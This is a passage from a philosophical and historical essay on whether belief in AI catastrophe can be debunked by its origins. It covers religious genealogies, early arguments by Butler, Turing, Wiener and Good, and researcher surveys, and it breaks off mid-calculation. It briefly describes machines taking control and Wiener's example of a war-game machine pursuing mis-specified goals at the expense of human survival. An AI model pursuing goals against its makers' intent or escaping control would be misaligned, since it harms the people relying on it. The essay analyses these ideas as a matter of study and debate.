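Srinivasan still thinks the genealogical critic reveals that anyone who keeps a belief that depends on her history, and takes it to be knowledge, must suppose she has had what Srinivasan calls good genealogical luck. Sometimes this is easy to accept. William Paley, who argued that living things show the work of a designer, died four years before Darwin was born. People who know about natural selection were lucky to be born later, and they can reasonably suppose that Paley would have agreed with them if he had seen the evidence. Srinivasan finds it harder to say the same about a sincere Catholic theologian who rejects her view that homosexuality is permissible, since she doesn't expect evidence or argument to persuade him.

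Belief in AI risk falls between these cases. Both sides can name observations that should change a reasonable opponent's mind. But the most decisive observation would be the catastrophe itself, and in the meantime people can disagree about how much the behaviour of present systems reveals about later ones.

According to Srinivasan, many genealogists want to know what a belief or concept does and whose power it supports, rather than to show that it is unjustified. On her reading, Nietzsche cared less about whether modern morality is true than about how it held back the exceptional people he called higher men. The historian Samuel Moyn has similarly argued that talk of human rights helped to legitimise Western intervention abroad while allowing inequality to grow. The philosopher John Tasioulas objects that we might as well blame justice or love for not having done enough to transform the world.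 Srinivasan replies that Moyn is explaining why talk of human rights became so successful, not blaming human rights for anything.

Some criticism of AI warnings is of this kind. Shyam Sankar's remark that pessimism helps companies raise funds is about an effect of the warnings. If he is right, the public has a reason to watch who gains money or authority from them. But a person could accept this and still think there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

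### Explanation and the problem of future facts

A crude explanationist would say you must give up a belief unless you are entitled to think that the fact you believe in helps explain why you believe it. This rule gives the right answer about Nysha, because she can no longer think that Namibia's butterflies had anything to do with what the book said. It also fits most of what people know by sight. You believe there is a tree in front of you because there is one and light from it reaches your eyes.

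The rule would also defeat every forecast. Korman and Locke give the example of Sonny, who believes that the sun will rise tomorrow. Tomorrow's sunrise can't have caused his belief, because it hasn't happened yet, but realising this gives him no reason to be less confident. Egeland reports a similar objection by the philosopher Shaun Nichols to Richard Joyce's version of the rule. Your intentions and expectations can fully explain why you believe that you will go to work at eight tomorrow, and you are justified in believing it even if a train strike then stops you. Nichols adds that the rule would condemn every false belief, including those that rest on good evidence. The chemist Lavoisier believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. There is no such fluid to explain his belief, but he may have had good reasons for it.

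A critic therefore can't discredit belief in AI catastrophe by pointing out that no catastrophe has caused it. Sankar objects that people were making these forecasts "since before AI was a thing", but the timing alone doesn't discredit them, because every forecast comes before the event. Their credibility depends on whether the forecasters had access to anything relevant to the event.

Korman and Locke once tried to solve the problem by requiring only that some fact from the same domain, or subject matter, explain the belief. Sonny passes this test because past sunrises explain what he expects. But his belief is also about tomorrow, and no fact about tomorrow explains it, so he fails if a belief needs a connection with every domain it concerns. If one domain is enough, Nysha passes too, because even an invented book about Namibia uses the country's name, and some facts about Namibia help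 explain why it has that name.

Barker has another objection to this proposal. Some philosophers think it is true that there are no unicorns but deny that there is any such thing as the fact of their absence. Someone with this view will conclude that no fact of the right kind explains his belief that there are no unicorns. The proposal requires only one connected domain, but on his view he has none, so he would have to stop believing that there are no unicorns. Barker needs to assume only that a person could reasonably hold this view of facts, not that it is correct. A reasonable person who held it would still believe that there are no unicorns.

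Barker is more optimistic about Sonny's belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. He suggests that the belief is connected with the conditional fact that if the sun has risen every day in the past, it will probably rise tomorrow. This fact holds now, although it concerns the future. Any forecaster needs something similar to connect what she has observed with what she expects.

A barometer shows how such a connection can work. Air pressure falls as a storm approaches, which moves the barometer's needle and leads the person reading it to expect a storm. The same area of low pressure brings the wind and rain, so it explains both the forecast and the storm, even though the storm comes too late to cause the forecast. Explanationists call this common explanation a third factor. In Sonny's case, the third factor is the earlier positions and movements of the sun and the earth.

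Korman and Locke argue that a third factor is still not enough. One problem is that third factors are too easy to find. The Big Bang helps explain everything, including both Namibia's butterflies and Nysha's belief in them. A more instructive problem comes from their story about a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which a passing proton leaves a visible streak. Jack learns from a reliable source that someone has fired a proton through the chamber, and he believes, without looking, that there is a streak in it. He then discovers that a mad neuroscientist implanted his habit of inferring streaks from protons. The neuroscientist knows nothing about physics and just likes the sound of the words "proton" and "streak".

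The proton explains both the streak and Jack's belief in it, so it qualifies as a third factor. Jack should still give up his belief, because although he has good information about the proton, he no longer has any reason to think that protons leave streaks.

Korman and Locke conclude that the facts a person treats as reasons for a belief must support it, given everything else she ought to accept. These facts can differ from the ones that explain the belief. Suppose Sonya sees a switch labelled "lights" in the "on" position, concludes that the lights in her room are on, and then learns that the switch controls another room. The lights in her own room may have allowed her to see the switch, in which case they help explain her belief. But she based her belief on the switch, which no longer supports it. On the final version of their test, a belief loses its justification when the person isn't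 entitled to think that the facts she treats as reasons support it.

Sonny passes this test, since he treats past sunrises as his reason and they support his expectation. Someone who expects the next raven to be black because all past ravens were black also passes. But if she ought to know that the next raven will come from an experiment on colour genes, the past ravens stop supporting her belief. Optimists about AI reason this way too. No technology has yet wiped out humanity, and this supports the expectation that AI won't, unless there is reason to think that AI differs from earlier technologies in a way that matters.

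Barker objects that the new account doesn't explain why learning a belief's origin defeats it when it does. Korman and Locke anticipated a similar complaint, that their test is trivial because it assumes we already know which facts support which beliefs. They answer that the test should depend on this, since it would be surprising if the rules for origins had nothing to do with the rules for evidence. Egeland similarly recommends looking at the believer's reasons, and compares the search for a special debunking principle to the search for Atlantis. A belief is unjustified if what moves the person to hold it is not a reason, if something else she knows defeats that reason, or if she doesn't properly base the belief on it. Inferring from the lack of agreement so far that there is no principle to find is a little hasty. But on both accounts, a critic of AI-risk belief should look at people's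 sustaining reasons, the reasons on which they hold the belief now.

### Applying the tests to AI-risk belief

A critic first has to be clear about which belief is on trial. Suppose that storms come on one day in ten, and that the barometer's needle drops before 80 per cent of storms but also on 10 per cent of the days without one. The chance of a storm after a drop is then

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47.

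Someone who sees a barometer's needle drop and believes that there will be a storm could easily be wrong. If she believes only that there is a substantial chance of a storm, she is right even if the day stays dry. Had the pressure been steady, the needle would probably not have dropped, and she would not have believed that a storm was a substantial possibility.

AI-risk belief is a belief about the chance of catastrophe, so its truth depends partly on present conditions, such as how well developers can control their systems. Those conditions can influence what people believe now. Critics should therefore ask whether people would still think the chance substantial if it were negligible, rather than whether they would still think so if humanity were going to escape a real danger by luck. Nobody can check these beliefs as they would check a barometer against thousands of days of weather, because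 there is no similar record of civilisations that built advanced AI.

The cloud chamber case suggests the most promising form of the religion critique. An AI researcher may know a great deal about how fast systems are improving, and that improvement might both explain her fear and help to cause a catastrophe. A critic can accept all this and still ask why she moves from "these systems will be very capable" to "there is a substantial chance that they will kill us". If she takes that step only because of an inherited story about the end of the world, she is in Jack's position despite her technical knowledge. But if she has arguments or experimental results that support the step, it doesn't matter that the story once made it seem natural.

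The table sets out what a critic would have to show on each test.

| Test | When a belief is in trouble | What a critic would have to show about AI-risk belief |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The person would still hold it if it were false. | Believers would think the chance of catastrophe substantial even if it were negligible, and they have no good reason to rule out that situation. |
| Safety | The person could easily have been wrong. | The method believers actually use could easily have given them a false estimate of this risk or of similar ones. The critic must identify the method without assuming that the estimate is wrong. |
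| Crude explanationism | The fact believed in doesn't help to explain the belief. | Only that a future catastrophe hasn't caused the belief. This is true of every forecast, so the test proves too much. |
| Explanationism based on support | The person isn't entitled to think that her reasons support it. | The facts believers rely on don't support a substantial chance of catastrophe. In particular, nothing but an inherited story takes them from capable AI to catastrophe. |
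| Independent reason | The person has good reason, apart from the belief itself, to think she is mistaken. | The process that produced the belief has a bad record or a known bias on questions of this kind. The critic must show this without assuming that AI is safe. |

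## Does the idea of AI catastrophe descend from religion?

The claim that an inherited story leads people from "these machines will be very capable" to "they may kill us all" is a historical one, so historians can check it. Shyam Sankar calls the warnings theological but doesn't trace how the theology reached the people who give them. Scholars of religion have tried to trace this and have found a good deal, but most of it concerns the hope that AI will save humanity, not the fear that AI will destroy it.

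### Inheritance, convergence and borrowed vocabulary

An idea can resemble an older one through inheritance, when a chain of people learned it from one another. It can also do so through convergence, when people arrive at similar ideas separately because they share a human nature or face a similar problem. Or the resemblance may lie only in borrowed vocabulary, when someone reaches an idea by another route and describes it in familiar words from an old story.

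In 1932 the mining engineer T. A. Rickard used biblical language to warn that modern weapons might destroy civilisation. Ben Landau-Taylor quotes him in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 Palladium essay on fears of technological doom. In a single passage Rickard alludes to the Gadarene swine, Belshazzar's feast and the ruin of Nineveh. But he was worried because of the First World War, and his argument that each war brings more destructive weapons than the last does not depend on these allusions.

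It is harder to tell inheritance from convergence, but useless features can be evidence of inheritance. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed in June 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that some machines have rudimentary organs, which are "perfectly useless" but mark descent from an earlier type. A useful part is weaker evidence of descent, because two designers with the same problem may invent it independently.

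The same reasoning applies to ideas. Suppose a feature of AI-risk belief is 90 per cent likely if the belief came from religion and 80 per cent likely if it didn't. Finding that feature multiplies the odds of a religious origin by only 1.125. A feature that is 50 per cent likely with a religious origin and 5 per cent likely without one multiplies the odds by ten. The terrible danger in both stories is weak evidence of a religious origin, because any warning of catastrophe would include one, whatever its source.

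A writer's own written account of where he got his idea can also settle the matter, as can comparisons between cultures. If people with no Christian or Jewish background form the same expectation from the same technical facts, the expectation doesn't depend on that background.

### Technology as a road to salvation

The historian David Noble made the broadest case for inheritance in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* quotes him as saying that he meant the connection between technology and religion "literally and historically". In his view, the two developed together, and religious belief still runs through the work of engineers. According to *Of God and the Machine*, the Los Angeles Times review of the book, he starts the story in the twelfth century, when some Christians came to see the useful arts as a way to recover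 the knowledge and the likeness to God that Adam lost in the Fall. Crafts gained a dignity they had lacked in classical times.

Noble titled his chapter on atomic weapons "Armageddon" and his chapter on AI "The Immortal Mind". According to The Frailest Thing, the AI chapter is about researchers who hoped to build a godlike intelligence without a body as a step towards living for ever. In *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, In Trust's reviewer found the history fascinating but thought Noble sometimes strained to fit everything into his pattern. Even if the pattern holds for AI, a hope of immortality is unlikely to have given rise to an expectation of extinction.

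Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more detailed comparison. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008) lists three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: a sense of not belonging in the present world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings into purified bodies fit to live there. Geraci finds all three in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010), these authors say that human bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die, but that technology will soon let people copy their minds into machines and live for ever as software. They also promise that sufficiently powerful computers will bring back the dead by simulating them. Almost all of these authors reject the God of the Bible, but Geraci thinks they use biblical themes of salvation to give their books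 authority.

Geraci supports his case by comparing the West with Japan. When Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals to welcome them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Popular books about Japanese robotics noted these connections but didn't promise that people would escape their bodies. This is the right kind of evidence because it shows what happens when the religion is different. But Japan differs from the United States in many other ways, and Geraci compares how people welcome robots, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. He also concedes that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity, although he thinks its origin is clear in hindsight. But Christianity is old and varied enough to contain something like most modern hopes, so it is easy to find a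 precedent in hindsight.

In 2026 The Immanent Frame, an online publication about religion and secularism, ran a series of essays on AI. In their introduction, *Digital intervention*, J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen treat AI as the latest chapter in Noble's history. They ask what the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses our own, could be except "an apocalyptic fantasy about a messianic robot God". They also find more recent origins in the spiritual experiments of the Californian counterculture. Like Noble's, their history is mainly about enthusiasm for technology.

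Sometimes the inheritance is explicit. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein interviews Lincoln Cannon, a leading theologian of Mormon transhumanism, who says that the resurrection of the dead and the technological singularity are "the same thing" in his mind. But Epstein explains the religious patterns that keep turning up among secular engineers by convergence: humans evolved those patterns to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future. If he is correct, someone raised without any religion could produce the same story, and AI-risk belief would share an origin with religion rather than descend from it. A critic could still argue that anxiety is a poor guide to the future, but that argument wouldn't depend on a religious origin.

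### Omnipotence, perfection and Teilhard de Chardin

Moynihan, the historian who draws the closest parallels between religion and the fear of AI, shares that fear. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he calls the risks "very real" and says he doesn't want to undermine the cause of AI safety. He is a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human existence.

One of Moynihan's parallels is the medieval debate about omnipotence. Many philosophers of the time thought that everything in the world had a reason to be as it was. Some Muslim and Christian theologians objected that this would limit God's freedom, and began to imagine what an agent of unlimited power could do to matter and minds. William of Ockham and others distinguished God's ordered power, which God exercises without breaking natural or moral law, from God's absolute power, which covers everything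 God could possibly do. Moynihan compares this with the distinction between a superintelligence aligned with human interests and one that isn't.

The resemblance is striking, but Moynihan doesn't show that any AI researcher got the idea from Ockham. Independent discovery is enough to explain the parallel, because anyone who thinks carefully about a very powerful agent will notice that you can't tell from its power what it will choose to do. Theologians noticed this about God, as have people living under kings about their rulers.

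Another parallel concerns perfection. In Greek, *teleios* (perfect) is related to *telos* (end) and to *teleute*, which can mean death. Neoplatonist philosophers taught that a mind becomes perfect by losing whatever makes it a separate being, and Christian thinkers applied this idea to history as a whole. Moynihan finds the same idea in the belief that intelligence must leave humankind behind to become perfect. He adds that Christians have long disagreed about whether to hurry towards perfection, with some, like Gregory of Nyssa in the fourth century, warning against reaching it too quickly. He sees the same division between people who want to accelerate AI and people who want to slow it down.

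But his evidence extends beyond Christianity. He points out that Sanskrit, Pali and Arabic words for spiritual perfection also suggest extinction. If Buddhists made the same association, a modern writer didn't necessarily get it from Augustine. Also, almost any great change that people expect will divide them into those who want it sooner and those who want it later.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest, is a much clearer case of religious descent. He believed that technological civilisation was building a kind of brain around the planet and that intelligence would eventually leave the human body. This would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind", and he compared the new being to a tumour that grows out of humanity and pushes it aside. His forecast includes machines of a sort, superhuman intelligence and the end of humanity, and he was open about its theological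 roots.

But Teilhard looked forward to all this, and he thought humanity had to disappear because intelligence was being perfected. In the usual argument for AI risk, a system with its own goals may kill people because they are in its way or because it can use the things they need, but nothing requires humanity to disappear. Someone can accept this argument and still think Teilhard's view of history is nonsense.

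### Eugenics and transhumanism

A documented path leads from Teilhard to the modern technology movements. The biologist Julian Huxley wrote the introduction to the 1959 English translation of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*. Two years earlier, Huxley had popularised the word "transhumanism", now the name of a movement to overcome human limits through technology. He was also a leading eugenicist and became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959.

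Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres trace part of this lineage to eugenics. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, summarises their argument in *Beginning the intelligence age*, published in The Immanent Frame. Gebru and Torres point to people and institutions that connect eugenics with present-day AI subcultures, and warn that the promised utopia may end in horrors like those of the twentieth century. They therefore regard aligning AI with the values of Silicon Valley's engineers as the greatest danger rather than a safeguard.

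James Hughes, a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that talk of TESCREAL works like a conspiracy theory. They said it bundles together movements that contradict one another and leaves out the left-wing writers who also hoped to improve humanity through technology. Their reply weakens the claim that the seven movements form one ideology with one origin, but the connections through particular people, such as Huxley, remain.

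Van Geuns instead objects that eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century, so links to it are too common to discredit everything that has them. She notes that statistics developed through and alongside eugenics. Nobody thinks a correlation is spurious because eugenicists helped develop the way to measure it.

The eugenic genealogy also fails to explain belief in AI catastrophe, because eugenicists handed down a programme for improving people, not a forecast that machines would exterminate them. If the programme is dangerous, that is a reason to worry about what AI companies are trying to achieve, as Gebru and Torres do.

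A critic can still connect AI-risk belief with transhumanism through Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. He founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, hoping to bring about superintelligence, and only later came to fear it. This is probably the best evidence that the modern movement inherited something from a tradition related to religious ones, namely an interest in superintelligence and an expectation that it would transform everything. The fear of extinction began when Yudkowsky gave up another part of that inheritance, the assurance that things would turn out well.

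### Apocalypse and extinction

In a 2020 book, Moynihan argued that human extinction is a modern idea, distinct from the religious idea of apocalypse. An apocalypse completes the moral order, because evil is finally defeated and its victims receive justice. He writes in his later article that "extinction heralds only the ending of sense". The only creatures known to care about right and wrong disappear, and the physical universe carries on without them.

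The table sets the forecast of extinction beside the two kinds of story that Geraci compares.

| | Ancient apocalypse | Moravec and Kurzweil | Extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the present | Evil makes good people suffer. | Bodies are slow, forgetful and mortal. | Nothing need be wrong with it. People have something to lose. |
| What brings the change | God | The evolution of technology | Technology that people fail to control |
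| Whether people can prevent it | No, God has ordained it. | No, progress is inevitable. | Perhaps, by not building it or by learning to control it. |
| What comes afterwards | A kingdom free of evil | Immortal minds in machines | A world without people |

The middle column closely follows the one to its left, as Geraci says, but the last column doesn't.

A critic may answer that apocalypses are frightening too. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares the fear of superintelligence to Gog and Magog, the enemies whose attack is a last trial before redemption. Many people who fear AI also believe it could bring enormous benefits. According to Landau-Taylor, Yudkowsky's view is that AI would create a permanent utopia if researchers gave it exactly the right goals on the first attempt. A view that includes both utopia and extermination looks more like heaven and hell than a forecast of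 extinction alone does.

This is still an unusual heaven and hell, because nobody goes to either on merit. People who warned about AI would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, and people who dismissed the warnings would also benefit if AI cured every disease. The two extremes also have a non-religious explanation. A machine powerful enough to achieve whatever it aims at could make the outcome very good or very bad, depending on its aim. But this doesn't explain why a good outcome should be perfect or permanent, so those features are better candidates for Butler's rudimentary organs.

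### What Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good argued

Butler wrote his letter four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* and argued by analogy with it. He said machines had developed with "gigantic strides" compared with animals and plants. People kept and improved the machines that served them best, much as natural selection acts on living things. He concluded that people were creating their own successors and would, in the course of ages, find themselves "the inferior race".

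He didn't predict extinction. The machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, so they would treat us as we treat horses and dogs, and we would probably be better off than we are now. (He nevertheless called for the immediate destruction of every machine, in a letter that is at least half a joke.)

Butler's language is sometimes religious. He says of the machines that "sin, shame, and sorrow will have no place among them", which sounds like the new earth in the Book of Revelation. But later in the same passage he lists "the insolence of office", a phrase from *Hamlet*, among the troubles they will escape. Such borrowings don't show that the fear of machines descends from either source.

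In the radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing (1951) proposed building a simple machine that could learn from experience and having a schoolmaster teach it. Once the method worked, he thought, machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" and saying that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. The title of Turing's talk is a joke about religion, and he remarked that anyone who built such machines would meet great opposition unless religious toleration had advanced since Galileo's time.

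Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave another reason to expect powerful machines to do harm. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discusses machines that learn and may develop strategies faster than their programmers can follow. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, quotes his example of a machine that plays war games. If the rules for winning differ from what a country really wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing every interest the country cares about, "even that of national survival". Wiener compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. The post expresses surprise at how much these passages overlap with later discussions of AI risk on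 the forum, which suggests that at least some of its members had worked out similar arguments without knowing Wiener's.

Wiener was not a purely secular thinker. Arc's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI* points to his book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), which compared the misuse of automation to the sin of sorcery, and maintains that theology was the real framework of his late thought. But his war game example does not depend on religion or legend, because it assumes only a machine that follows the rules it has, which may not be the rules its makers would have wanted.

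The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, made the argument about speed in 1965. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual activities would also be better than we are at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good was more hopeful than this condition suggests, and began his paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine soon.

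The four men stated all the premises of the modern argument, namely that machines may succeed us, learn faster than we do, pursue goals that differ from ours, and improve themselves. They drew less alarming conclusions from these premises, and none of them forecast that AI would soon kill everyone. Something besides these reasons may have moved them, as it may move anyone, but a historian who thinks so needs better evidence than a resemblance to religion. The line of descent their texts document runs from Darwin to Butler to Turing.

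### Why popular fears of technological doom began after 1918

Landau-Taylor looked for when large numbers of people began to fear that technology would destroy civilisation. He found no such fear at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Benjamin Franklin watched early balloons and saw that air power would transform war, but hoped it would persuade kings to stop fighting. In the nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. With the First World War, almost every commentator in the West suddenly became afraid that new weapons would end civilisation.

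The closest precedent he finds is the millenarian movements of Christian societies, whose members expected Christ to return and transform the world into a permanent utopia. He thinks the match is poor because they didn't expect destruction or think technology would bring about the change. But he finds the psychological effects on believers "remarkably similar".

If Christian ideas of the apocalypse were enough to make people fear technology, the fear should have been common in the nineteenth century, when railways and factories were spreading through very religious societies. The fear came instead after a war in which machines killed people on a scale nobody living had seen. Landau-Taylor says that people correctly concluded from this that weapons would keep getting more destructive, but went too far in expecting civilisation to collapse.

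Landau-Taylor's dates are for popular fears, so Butler's letter doesn't contradict them. But they show only when the fear spread, not where people got the form of it. People can know an old story for a long time before an event makes it seem relevant. Landau-Taylor also says that many people before 1914 believed humanity was leaving such horrors behind, and that the war demolished their view of the world. They may then have been ready for another account of where history was going.

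### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

Philosophers had already argued about whether belief in progress was itself a religious idea in secular form. Karl Löwith claimed in 1949 that modern people got this belief by secularising eschatology, the Christian doctrine of the last things. Christians had taught that history was moving towards salvation, and modern thinkers kept the idea that history moves towards a goal but left out God. Since these thinkers claimed to have broken with dogma, Löwith concluded that they had no right to the idea. Moynihan, who describes the dispute, calls Löwith's argument an attempt at "genealogical undermining".

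Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 with a different history. Medieval Christians waited for an end that didn't come. As the delay went on, communities began to see history as something they made themselves, through the insights and inventions they accumulated. Belief in progress grew out of that experience. But people had also learned from Christianity to expect an answer about where history as a whole was heading. When the Christian answer failed, they looked for one in the idea of progress. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation", because a new idea had moved into a position that an old one had left empty.

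He also pointed out that in eschatology an event breaks into history from outside, whereas a believer in progress extrapolates from what is already happening within history.

On this account, there is nothing wrong with a modest belief in progress, such as the belief that medicine has improved, until people stretch it into a claim about the purpose or final goal of history. Moynihan's example of someone with an inherited expectation is Bertrand Russell, a firm atheist who wrote with great feeling that the eventual heat death of the universe seemed to make all human effort pointless. Moynihan thinks Russell could feel cheated of eternity only because part of him still expected it.

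Moynihan suggests that something similar may be happening with AI risk. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe extrapolate from systems that people are building, so their reasoning is structured like belief in progress rather than eschatology. But there may still be a vacant position for a story about how everything ends, and AI may have filled it. Landau-Taylor remarks that demand for technological apocalypses seems much greater than supply, which is what one would expect if the position were vacant.

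The most plausible claim for a religious origin is that people inherited the question from religion but worked out the answer for themselves. This fits the late date of the popular fear and the secular reasons that Butler, Turing and the others gave, and it explains why people use religious language about the subject. It is much less useful to a critic than Löwith's version would have been. The religious origin would explain why people care so much about the answer, but whether the answer is right would still depend on the evidence for it.

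### From the ancestry of an idea to a person's reasons

Suppose a historian found an unbroken chain of influence from the Book of Revelation to the conversation in which a researcher first heard about AI extinction. The chain would explain why the possibility occurred to her, but she might believe in it for other reasons. Chemistry developed partly from the work of alchemists who wanted to make gold, but chemists' belief in the periodic table doesn't rest on that wish. To debunk the researcher's belief, a critic would have to meet the two conditions that Guy Kahane set in the case of Karl Marx's skin disease, which requires knowing how people like her were persuaded.

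Critics of the belief in AI catastrophe also hold ideas that descend from religion. Moynihan observes that people who expose secular beliefs as religious often assume that their own thinking is free of theology. Someone who dismisses the danger because technology has always made life better holds a belief that Löwith traced to Christianity. If a religious origin discredits the fear of catastrophe, it also discredits this confidence in technology.

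An inherited frame can still distort the timing in a belief that people hold for good reasons. Landau-Taylor thinks that each popular scenario of doom leaps without justification from the claim that a catastrophe is possible to the claim that it is coming soon. Someone who grew up with stories in which the end is always near may find a short timeline natural before she has examined it. Turing, whose time frame was a thousand years, did not make this leap, and Landau-Taylor notes that Yudkowsky deliberately avoids naming dates. Short timelines can have good support, for example if measured progress is fast and steady. The frame is therefore a reason to check the evidence for a date, but not to assume that the date should be later.

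It can also distort how people imagine the catastrophe. Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, says that apocalyptic narratives present a disaster as inevitable and yet avoidable if people act now. These claims are consistent if the disaster is inevitable only when nobody acts, as when a doctor says that a patient will die without an operation. Extinction would be final whatever stories people had heard, but the stories may lead them to assume that it must come in one decisive moment. They may then overlook a gradual loss of control, which people could notice and reverse. In an earlier essay, *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, Hughes says that millennial thinking can make people underestimate a catastrophic risk as well as overestimate it, and can leave them fatalistic about reducing it. So a person who discovers this influence on her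 thinking doesn't yet know whether to raise or lower her estimate.

Moynihan worries most about the expectation of a perfect end state. Some people seem to believe that an aligned superintelligence would answer every question and end every disagreement, and that humanity should then make the answers permanent and spread them through the universe. He sees this as a version of the Christian hope for a thousand years of happiness after ordinary history ends. He objects that people reason by correcting themselves, which takes time and never finishes, and he asks what a value would be worth if nobody could revise it. He admits that he may have overreached in the same way at the end of his own book.

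He also warns that people who think perfection is within reach may act rashly to get it. Someone who expects a flawless and permanent world has a reason to accept a higher risk of extinction to reach it. If AI developers think this way, the religious inheritance makes a catastrophe more likely.

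## How do people come to believe in AI catastrophe, and is the process reliable?

Shyam Sankar's argument works only if a religious longing or ideology explains why people today believe in AI risk. The history of the idea can't establish that. People can arrive at the belief in at least six ways, and most believers have probably followed more than one.

| Process | When it responds to the real danger | When it would produce the belief anyway |
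|---|---|---|
| Argument | The person checks each step and lowers her estimate when one fails. | She accepts weak steps because she already likes the conclusion. |
| Trust in others | The people she trusts know the subject and reached their views separately. | They are repeating one another. |
| Selection into a community | People join for unrelated reasons and then examine the question. | People join because they already find the idea plausible, and then take the agreement around them as confirmation. |
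| Fear, or a wish for significance | The feeling makes her investigate. | The feeling fixes her estimate. |
| Professional interest | Her job shows her relevant facts. | Her income or standing depends on the answer. |
| Observation of AI systems | She learns how the systems usually behave. | She hears only about the alarming cases. |

Religion could influence several of these processes. A longing for God might affect belief through the wish for significance, and an ideology might do so through a community. But each process can also go wrong in someone with no religious background, so a critic who shows that a process is unreliable still has to show that religion is involved.

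### Two critics with different explanations

Sankar says that an ideology took over the minds of researchers. Ball thinks the AI companies spread the story by cultivating a myth of exceptionally clever men who build things nobody else can understand, which implies that a product of such genius must be dangerous. The companies also presented technical progress as a law of nature. Politicians and journalists had few means of criticising these claims, and Ball thinks the companies were so successful that they now seem to believe the myth themselves.

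Ball and Sankar each have trouble explaining the people the other explains best. Ball has to explain Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came to fear superintelligence long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so their publicity can't have persuaded him. Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an early warning. Sankar has to explain Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks for decades before he became alarmed.

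The two stories also imply different behaviour. If companies promote the danger to make their products look powerful, their executives should sound at least as alarmed in public as in private. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon as saying the opposite, that executives choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately. Coxon himself believes in AI catastrophe, but he is reporting conversations he heard rather than making a forecast, and other employees could confirm or deny them.

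Each critic's explanation can debunk the belief only if it is the main one. If either the industry's publicity or effective altruism persuaded most believers, the other played a minor part. A third critic could combine the two explanations, since a belief produced by two processes that don't track the truth is no better than a belief produced by one, but he would still have to show that evidence and argument contributed nothing. Neither Sankar nor Ball has shown that.

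### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the future of the technology since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, whose results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, describes the survey's design. In December 2024 the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

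One question asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across this question and two variants, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania emphasises the spread of the answers, a quarter of which were at or below 1 per cent, and concludes that non-experts have no consensus to rely on.

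On these figures, belief in AI risk is common well outside one movement. The survey also shows little sign of a shared creed. When asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent of researchers chose a faster pace than the present one, 29 per cent the present pace and 34 per cent a slower one. If the questions about pace and catastrophe reached comparable samples, at least one researcher in six gave catastrophe a 10 per cent chance or more without choosing a slower pace. More respondents worried about AI-generated falsehoods (83 per cent) than about a powerful AI with badly set goals (46 per cent).

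Most people who received the survey didn't answer it, however. If one in ten answered and half of those gave at least 10 per cent, the survey by itself guarantees only that about one in twenty of the people invited hold that view. The rest depends on how similar the silent majority is. Suppose the true share is 30 per cent, not 51. Worried researchers would then have to be about 2.4 times as likely to answer as the others,

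(0.51 / 0.49) / (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 2.4.

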